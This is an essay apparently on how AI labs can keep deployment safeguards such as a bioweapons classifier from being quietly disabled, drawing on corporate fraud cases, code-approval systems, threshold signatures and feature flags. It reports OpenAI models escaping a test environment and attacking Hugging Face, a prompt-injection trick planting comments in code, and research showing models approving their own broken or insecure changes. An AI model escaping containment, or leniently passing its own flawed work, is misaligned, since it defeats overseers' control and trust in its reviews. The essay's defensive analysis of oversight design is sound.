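*A Staffer Ordered to Commit Fraud Balked, Then Caved* (Pulliam, 2003, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that WorldCom accounting managers Betty Vinson and Troy Normand decided to resign after making the first large false entries in 2000. Chief financial officer Scott Sullivan persuaded them to stay. Both later pleaded guilty, and Vinson went to prison.

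The company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the transfers in the spring of 2002 while reviewing capital spending. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She instead reported the transfers to the chair of the board's audit committee and consulted KPMG, which had recently replaced Arthur Andersen as the outside auditor. On June 25 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly transferred $3.85 billion and had fired Sullivan.

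Cooper's department reported to Sullivan for most purposes, but it could also go to the audit committee, and it had managed to get into the accounting system and read the entries. WorldCom had repeatedly refused Andersen access to the same computerized ledger. The case is only partly encouraging about internal audit, because the fraud had gone on for about three years by then, and for most of that time the internal auditors had concentrated on the business's efficiency and left the accounts to Andersen.

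### Sarbanes-Oxley and management override

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom's announcement. Section 404 requires a public company's management to report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The section doesn't list which duties to separate. But if poor separation creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts would go undetected, the company has a "material weakness", and its management can't report that the controls are effective.

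Labs have no general equivalent for deployment restrictions. An annual report of this kind would at least require a lab to write down who can change its classifier and have somebody test whether the permissions match. It would offer less protection against orders from the top. Another part of the law requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's accounts and controls, and at WorldCom Sullivan would have been one of the two, as chief financial officer.

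Auditing standards therefore treat management override as a separate risk. *International Standard on Auditing 240*, which covers fraud, says that the risk varies between companies but "is nevertheless present in all entities". Auditors can't rule it out, however honest a company's managers or careful its procedures appear. On every audit, they must test a sample of accounting entries, review management's estimates for bias, and ask whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose. They look especially closely at entries made at the end of a reporting period, because managers know by then how far they are from their targets.

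An auditor at a lab could work in much the same way. Besides checking that the cutoff belongs to the misuse team, they could pull every change made to the classifier in the two weeks before a launch, look for changes by people who had only just received permission to make them, and ask to see the reasons. The capability assessments used to decide whether a model needs the classifier resemble accounting estimates, and an auditor could check whether their results tend to be convenient for the lab.

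### Société Générale

Separation of duties can fail without any order from above, as it did at the French bank Société Générale. In January 2008 the bank discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had built up positions of about €50 billion. Closing them left it with a loss of €4.9 billion. Like other banks, Société Générale separated its traders from the staff who recorded, confirmed and checked their trades. Kerviel had worked in one of those support departments before becoming a trader.

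He hid the risk by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones. According to the bank, he chose kinds of trade that didn't need immediate confirmation or cash payments, and canceled or replaced them before a check would have exposed them. More than 70 alerts failed to stop him. When control staff asked questions, he gave them explanations or forged emails. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, found that control staff had generally followed their procedures but had seldom gone further, even when an answer was implausible.

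Kerviel said his superiors had known what he was doing and ignored it. The Paris criminal court and the appeal court rejected this claim in 2010 and 2012. But in 2016 the Versailles Court of Appeal cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's control failures had contributed to the loss.

An engineer who moves from a lab's safeguards team to its deployment team would likewise lose the old permissions but remember which changes trigger an alert, how often anyone reviews the configuration, and which explanations usually satisfy the reviewer. A lab can reduce this problem by varying its checks and having auditors confirm each person's account with someone else, but neither remedy would have stopped Sullivan.

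*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases that the association's members investigated. They named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases and a lack of controls in 32%. Owners and executives committed 19% of the frauds, with a median loss of $500,000, compared with $60,000 for ordinary employees. The 2022 edition found a median loss of $57,000 when one person acted alone and $219,000 when three or more colluded.

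These cases came to light and members chose to report them, so they may not represent fraud in general. Executives also have access to more money, and large schemes may need more people. Still, the figures fit the cases above. Controls often exist when a fraud happens, and the people best placed to get around them do the most damage.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates assessing a model's dangers from deciding whether to release it. Staff test the model and write reports on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

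The advisory group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group can tell colleagues that it disagrees but can't block a decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who overruled the group would therefore leave an internal record.

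The framework is stricter with engineers than with the chief executive. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI requires separation of duties in access to systems and data, and says that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". So an engineer needs a colleague's approval to alter an important server, while the chief executive can accept a risk of severe harm without anyone else's approval. Most companies work this way, with some justification, because somebody has to make the final decision and a single named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But this exempts the chief executive, the person most likely to face pressure over a launch date, from the separation that binds everyone else.

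OpenAI may still change these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra approached the highest danger level for hacking. In the July breach, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### The Preparedness team

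That August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly assigned areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its earlier report and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that both sides agreed that separate risks had separate leaders, and that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

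OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the restructuring as an improvement that would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That is a reasonable goal, since a biologist who sits with the people training a model may find a problem months before an outside reviewer would. But assessors who work closely with developers and share their deadlines may find it harder to tell them to stop. How much independence the assessors have lost, if any, depends on who sets their pay and priorities. OpenAI has published little about that beyond the reporting line to Jain.

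Whichever account is more accurate, OpenAI's management could change who led the work without asking anyone outside the company. A lab's management could use the same power to merge the team that sets a classifier's cutoff into the team that releases it.

### The October dismissals

Three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, made a more serious complaint in October 2026. All three had worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said OpenAI had fired them on pretexts, to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

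NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their accounts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the attack. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI, adds that Wang said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

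OpenAI rejects this version. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, the company strongly agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

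The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. A lab also has to be able to dismiss staff who misuse confidential information. If Wang's account of the inbox is correct, her access to it is an example of a permission that should have ended when she no longer needed it.

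But the company investigated the three, judged them and fired them, and it could have done so whether its reasons were good or bad. Even if a lab's software lets only the misuse team change a cutoff, it can't stop the lab from firing team members who refuse to change it. The three also said their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could be true even if OpenAI acted fairly, and regardless of any protection whistleblower law gives them.

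### Reporting to a board committee

One remedy is for the people who check a restriction to report to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (2013), for example, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the part of the board that supervises management, and the head of risk management must be able to go to the board directly. A lab could give its classifier auditor the same protections.

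OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might play this part. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, but its nonprofit kept control under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A Stanford law professor told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, including the right to halt releases.

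The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two campaign groups, cites May 2026 court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. This is better evidence than a written power alone, although outsiders don't know which models were delayed or for how long.

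The safety committee's independence is less certain. When the campaign groups wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Later in September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He observes the company's board meetings but has no vote, so he is the committee's second member who is not a director of the company.

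A board can also have a power that it can't use for long. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. That dispute was not about a deployment restriction, and blocking a single change to a classifier is a much smaller demand than replacing a chief executive. Even so, an executive with the support of staff and investors may be able to outlast a committee.

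The greater weakness is that the committee may not hear about a quiet reversal. A committee that reviews major releases will hear about a new model, but lowering a safeguard on a model already in use involves no launch. OpenAI's framework partly covers this, because it applies to a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the earlier safety report no longer reasonably applies as a result. Removing a bioweapons classifier should qualify. But someone still has to notice the change, decide that it is significant, and report it, and those people work for OpenAI's management.

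The committee seems poorly equipped to find such a change itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The groups also couldn't tell whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's incident responders had connected suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on June 27 and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

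Changes to the written rules reach the committee more reliably. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for complying with California and EU law, the company presents material updates to the committee and publishes an explanation within 30 days of the update. OpenAI makes no similar promise about who holds which role or what the live configuration contains.

WorldCom's audit committee was in much the same position before Cooper approached it. It had the authority to act but didn't know that it needed to. To be useful to a lab's committee, an auditor would need to read the live systems without going through management. The committee would set the auditor's pay and be notified automatically whenever someone reassigned a role that affects the classifier or cut off the auditor's access. An executive could still order the classifier removed, but could no longer keep the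 matter quiet by replacing the person who refused.

### Reporting to an outside body

An outside auditor isn't employed by the lab, but it may still risk losing a contract and usually needs the lab's permission to see anything. Andersen was formally independent of WorldCom, yet it continued its audit after the company refused it access to the ledger. The board's investigators also found that Andersen privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client and never told the audit committee. In response, Sarbanes-Oxley made the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, so that management no longer chooses who checks its accounts.

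AI labs are starting to give outside evaluators access. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the October dismissals as a reason to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations are to independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, under terms that cover on-site access, disputes and publication.

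These assessors could catch a missing classifier that a frightened employee would not mention. But they are at OpenAI by invitation, and a lab under pressure could narrow what they look at or decline to renew their access. If the board's safety committee held the contract, management would need the committee's agreement to end it. If the contract also required the assessors to announce any early end to their access, people outside the lab would learn of it, even if the assessors could not say what they had found.

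## When does requiring several approvals stop a change?

Separation of duties assigns the steps of a task to different people. Multi-party approval requires several people to agree to the same step, such as putting a new version of a classifier on the live servers. If this rule exists only in a written policy, the servers will still run a change that lacks the second approval. The rule is much harder to ignore if the servers can run only changes the approvers have accepted.

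### How Google's servers refuse unreviewed code

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check of this kind. Borg runs programs in Google's data centers. Google says it launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week for services that include Search and YouTube. The check is meant to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data without authorization, whether the employee means harm, has lost control of an account or has access by mistake.

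Suppose a lab that promised to run a bioweapons classifier on all general traffic copied this design, and an engineer wanted to raise the classifier's cutoff so that it blocked less. The change would go through four steps:

1. The engineer submits the change to the company's central store of code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the affected system. Settings go through the same review as code, so the engineer can't leave the code alone and slip in a new cutoff when launching the program.
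2. An isolated build system turns the approved code into a program. It also issues a signed certificate that lists the code it used and a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any later change to the file produces a different one.
3. The engineer asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, an account that belongs to the program instead of a person. Borg compares the program and its settings with the policy for that identity, even if the engineer has permission to deploy.
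4. If the program meets the policy, Borg starts it and issues the cryptographic credentials it needs to get data from other services. If it doesn't, Borg won't start it.

The credentials would be especially useful to a lab. The system that stores the model's weights could release them only to programs with the right credentials, and the lab could issue those credentials only to versions that include the classifier. An engineer who set up a server without the classifier would then be unable to load the model onto it.

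Another process checks running programs against the current policy at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a program no longer complies. This would catch one that passed under an old policy, but it leaves the owners to decide what to do.

The design has several gaps. Each team writes the policy for its own service, and changing a policy takes the same review as changing code, so two people who agree can loosen it. Google allows approved exceptions, and a few services turn the check off. For some work, Google uses other controls instead of advance human review. This includes the repeated small experiments of machine learning, which make up much of what an AI lab does.

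Google promises only to stop people from acting alone. If a chief executive ordered one engineer to write the change and another to approve it, Borg would run it. But the executive would need both engineers to comply, and the code would stay on file for at least 18 months.

### The emergency override

A developer at Google can skip the launch check without anyone's prior approval by setting an emergency flag and giving a written reason. The override exists because reviewing code during an outage could prolong it, and because the check itself might fail and block every release. The system records the reason and a snapshot of the code, then notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

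The override lets a change go ahead without approval, so the control only discloses it. This is reasonable during an outage, but an executive who wants a classifier removed for a launch weekend could have an engineer declare an emergency and answer questions afterward. Both teams that receive the notice work for the company. Google calls the override a last resort but mentions no time limit on it. At a lab, the frequency of overrides would help show whether staff treat the approval rule as optional.

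### Two unreviewed changes to Grok

Two edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025 escaped review in different ways. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a former OpenAI employee had made the February edit, which shielded Musk and Trump, without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said Musk had not been involved. One person had been able to rewrite the instructions of a widely used chatbot, and nobody reviewed the change before it reached users.

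By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it didn't stop the "white genocide" edit. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said its review process had been "circumvented", but didn't say who did it or how. The company promised stricter checks on edits and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

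A launch check like Google's would probably have stopped both edits if it covered prompts as well as code. xAI's wording suggests that its servers accepted a new prompt even if nobody had reviewed it, although the person could also have used an emergency route or a colleague's account. The check would still have let through any prompt that Musk wanted and two employees approved.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

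Approval from two companies should be harder for one executive to control than approval from two colleagues. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. When a model reached certain capability thresholds, the board would review it before its first release. Staff documented the model's risks and what they had done about them. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

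Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a less flattering account to the *New York Times* in June 2024 (republished by the NZ Herald). He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the board hadn't approved the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

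Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft reportedly later reversed the denial and acknowledged that some users had received results from an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. In 2023 the company had told Semafor only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". OpenAI replied to the *Times* in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

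*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* supports Kokotajlo's account. It summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, whose sources included insiders. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. Altman also told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

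More testimony came out in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyer put this claim to an expert witness as something still to be proved.

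The accounts differ in strength, but in each, people had to take someone's word for whether a review had happened or was needed. If Microsoft's servers had refused to load a new OpenAI model without the safety board's signature, the test in India would have required either that signature or an override with somebody's name on it. Murati could have asked to see a signed exemption, and Toner could have counted the signed approvals.

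### Approvals that an administrator can't forge

Ordinary approval software stores approvals in a database. An administrator may be able to add an approver, lower the required number from three to one, or record a false approval directly. A threshold signature prevents the last of these. It is a digital signature that takes a set number of people to produce, and anyone can check it against a public key.

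Suppose any three of five people may approve a change. Let *x* be the secret signing key. The system hides *x* in a random curve, *f*(*z*) = *x* + *az* + *bz*², and gives person *i* the value *f*(*i*) as a share. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore its value at zero, which is *x*. Two points are consistent with every possible *x*, so two people who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

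The signers never need to assemble the key *x*. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes *s* = *k* + *ex*, where *k* is a fresh random number and *e* is a hash that depends on the message. Because *x* is a weighted sum of any three shares, each of the three signers can compute *k*ᵢ + *e*λᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ is their part of *k*, *x*ᵢ is their share and λᵢ is its weight. The three results add up to *s*. Practical schemes add steps to stop a dishonest signer from manipulating the random numbers, and let the group create the shares jointly so that nobody ever sees *x*.

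Since *e* depends on the message, a signature for one classifier setting isn't valid for another. An administrator who fully controls the approval database still can't produce a signature that the third person refused to give.

But something has to check the signature. When a rollup's security council approves an upgrade on Ethereum, thousands of computers with different owners check its signature. A lab's own servers would check the signature on a classifier setting, so an administrator who could delete the check or substitute a different public key would not need the approvers' signature. The lab could store the public key in tamper-resistant chips that accept a replacement only if the old key signs it. To get around the check, an executive would then have to move the model to other machines, which takes more people and time.

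A basic threshold signature also doesn't reveal which three people signed. A lab that wants to hold approvers accountable could give each one a separate key and require three ordinary signatures, which identify the signers and are just as hard to forge. Either method proves that enough keyholders signed, but not that they were free to refuse or understood what they were signing.

### What the Bybit signers saw

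In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft up to then. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korean hackers. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what the approvers saw.

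The attackers had broken into Safe{Wallet}, the outside service through which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how they replaced part of Safe{Wallet}'s web page with code that acted only on Bybit's wallets. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to the right destination. According to Communications of the ACM, their keys were on separate hardware devices, but they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices.

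The signatures were genuine, so requiring five signers would probably not have helped if all five had relied on the same page. Someone who wanted to weaken a lab's classifier could likewise describe the change as "Classifier configuration, version 14, latency fix". The signature would cover a hash of the new file, and a person couldn't tell from the hash what had changed.

A lab could instead show approvers what a change does. Before each vote, an independent system could send the same few thousand harmful test requests to the old and new versions and report the percentage each one blocked. If that fell from 98% to 40%, the approvers would know that the change let more harmful requests through, whatever its description said. The person requesting the change should not control that system, and at least one approver should read the results through a different tool from the others.

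### Does a second approver make people more careful?

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle in a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a briber could send an official up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favor. The favor cost the official 4 points and earned the briber 16, but it cost the public 24, taken from other participants' earnings or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions did not mention corruption.

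In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, either could block the deal by refusing to agree.

| Who decided | Share of possible deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
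| Two officials splitting the bribe | 42% |

If two officials had each independently agreed to 25% of deals, only about 6% would have gone through. Each extra point in the bribe also raised the chance of a deal more for pairs (about 11 percentage points) than for single officials (about 6). Schikora concluded from the messages that the wish for profit dominated the discussions and displaced concern for others.

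The lower rate among single officials doesn't establish that people are more honest alone. Some of them may have kept the bribe and done nothing in return, which also counted as a failed deal. The stakes were small, with average earnings of about €14, and nobody had a boss or a job to lose.

Approvers who own shares in a lab gain from a launch, while the harm from a missing safety classifier falls mostly on other people. If they discuss the change, they may find more reasons to approve it than to refuse. A lab could have approvers vote separately and make the first vote final, so that nobody can talk a colleague out of a refusal.

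*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to make a decision together, to the people offering bribes. It made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The equivalent in a lab would be to require two people to request a change, which might help more among colleagues who expect to keep working together.

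The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people could reduce security. His example was guards at American nuclear facilities, which many experts wanted to increase after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One reason is social shirking, in which each guard takes less care because others are also watching. Another is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several guards at once, as the altered web page did at Bybit. Extra protection can also lead an organization to take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

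Shirking can cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer alone would catch a harmful change 80% of the time. If a second reviewer joins and they rely on each other so much that each catches only half of such changes, the chance that at least one catches a given change is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The pair does better than the lone reviewer only if each still catches more than about 55%.

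In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of a security system that kept adding guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three arguments. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards or engineers shirk. A lab can reduce shirking by giving each approver a separate job. One might rerun the tests on harmful requests while another compares the new setting with the wording of the public promise.

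### When AI writes and reviews the code

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Labs can also have models review the changes. Google's rule calls for approval by an engineer other than the author, and it's not obvious whether a second copy of the model that wrote the code should count as another engineer.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged code and other actions. The models often rated their work as safer or more correct in the conversation where they had just produced it than in a new conversation where the user presented the same work.

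In one test, models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether the fixes were correct. When they rated the fixes in a new conversation, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. That chance fell to 89% when the model rated its fix in the same response and 92% when it did so in the next turn. In those two cases, the models were more lenient mainly toward broken fixes, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. In another setting, the researchers hid comments in the code to trick models into writing insecure changes. The models were about five times more likely to approve those changes when they judged them as their own earlier work.

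Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A lab can therefore easily remove much of the problem by starting a new conversation for each review. It should also test reviewers on their own output, since Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other people's code can make a reviewer look more reliable than it is. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

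*Style, Not Self* (2026) found less favoritism when models compared short programs without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's about 64% of the time when judging the same pairs. Much of Claude's remaining preference came from favoring code with written explanations. When only one of the two solutions had an explanation, Claude chose it 84% of the time. After the researchers made the programs' style uniform, they found no significant self-preference.

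That is reassuring about favoritism, but the models may still not be independent reviewers. All three tended to prefer the same solutions, and two reviewers that both favor tidy, well-explained code could approve a harmful change that looks tidy. L2BEAT counts council members from the same organization as one signer, and a lab could likewise count all copies of a model as one reviewer. Using models from different companies should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same problems.

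An executive can't threaten to fire an AI reviewer, but someone with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions, replace it with a more lenient model or rerun it until it approves. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful change one time in 20, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one approval. The reviewer's instructions and model version therefore need the same protection as the classifier's cutoff, and a rejection should stand until a person overturns it.

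People can't read everything that AI writes, but a lab could require human approval for every change to the classifier's cutoff, the system prompt or the rules that route requests to the model, since comparatively few changes should touch these. AI reviewers could search the rest for changes that affect the restriction indirectly, such as a new route to the model that skips the classifier. An approver who reads only an AI's summary of a change is relying on a single source, as Bybit's signers did when they relied on one screen. For the few settings that implement a public promise, the approver should look at the setting itself.

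## Can a feature flag be locked against its owner?

An approval rule protects a classifier only if it covers every way of switching the classifier off. The quickest way is often a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a running program on or off without new code.

*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a flag as a switch between two paths in a program, one for "on" and one for "off". Each time a request reaches the switch, the program looks up the flag's current value, which the company stores separately from the code. The result can also depend on who sent the request, so the same program may treat two customers differently at the same moment. Companies use flags to try a feature on 1% of users, to reserve features for paying customers, or to shut down a resource-heavy part of a website when traffic surges. Operators need that last kind of flag to work extremely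 quickly, without waiting for a new release.

@Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that Meta engineers can change a setting on more than a million servers within seconds, and that thousands of employees make such changes in their regular work. The company's servers commonly perform trillions of lookups of these settings. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* gives the example of a web server that shows one user English text and another Portuguese.

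### A classifier that is off for some customers

Suppose the lab in the running example controls its bioweapons classifier with a flag. When a request arrives, the server goes down a list of rules and applies the first one that matches:

| Order | Who the rule matches | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology laboratories that the lab has vetted | Off |
| 2 | Accounts that spend more than $1 million a year | Off |
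| 3 | Everyone else | On |

The first rule is the exemption the lab's promise allows. An executive had someone add the second rule the day before a launch, after two large customers complained about blocked requests. Adding it took less than a minute. The classifier's code and cutoff haven't changed, and an engineer who checks will find the classifier running.

An outside tester would probably miss the change too. If the lab had switched the classifier off for a random 1% of accounts, a tester with ten accounts would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of having an affected account, and would need 299 accounts to raise that chance to 95%. Under the spending rule, a tester who spends less than $1 million would have no chance of this, however many accounts they open.

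A company can even target such a rule at the people checking on it. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber employees had used a tool called Greyball to tag suspected city inspectors and show them a version of the app with fake cars, which kept them from catching drivers. Uber then said it would stop using the tool against regulators.

### Knight Capital

A flag's effect depends on the code that reads it, so you can't tell what the flag does from its value alone. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one of its servers had the wrong code. The SEC, the US securities regulator, set out the timeline in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

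Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would start only the new code.

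Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Starting at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, so the flag started Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

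Knight wasn't deceiving anyone, and locking the flag would not have helped, because it already had the value Knight intended. A lab that locks a setting must also control the code that interprets it. Engineers often respond to an outage by returning to an earlier version of the code. If that version predates the classifier, the restriction disappears even though the flag is still on. The lab could prevent this by configuring its servers to reject any version older than the one that introduced the classifier.

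Regulators already required Knight's chief executive to certify its trading controls every year, and he had signed a certification that March. The reviews for that certification had not covered whether Knight needed controls on unused code.

### FTX

At the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a setting did what the chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, wanted, and he hid it from customers and investors.

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money if they put up collateral. It told a US regulator that its software recalculated each customer's position every 30 seconds and sold the customer's assets if the collateral fell too low. This was supposed to protect everyone else on the exchange from one trader's losses. In testimony to Congress in May 2022, Bankman-Fried called the software "safe, tested and conservative". According to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client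 money* (2022), he didn't mention that it exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled.

Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that Bankman-Fried had ordered him and the engineer Nishad Singh to add an "allow negative" feature for Alameda's account in 2019, Courthouse News reported. Morris's *Alameda Research used customer funds as early as 2019, Gary Wang testifies* describes the feature as a setting that applied to specific customers. Prosecutors used FTX's code records to date the change to July 31, 2019. That same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's" (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried wanted to shut down trading firm Alameda weeks before FTX*).

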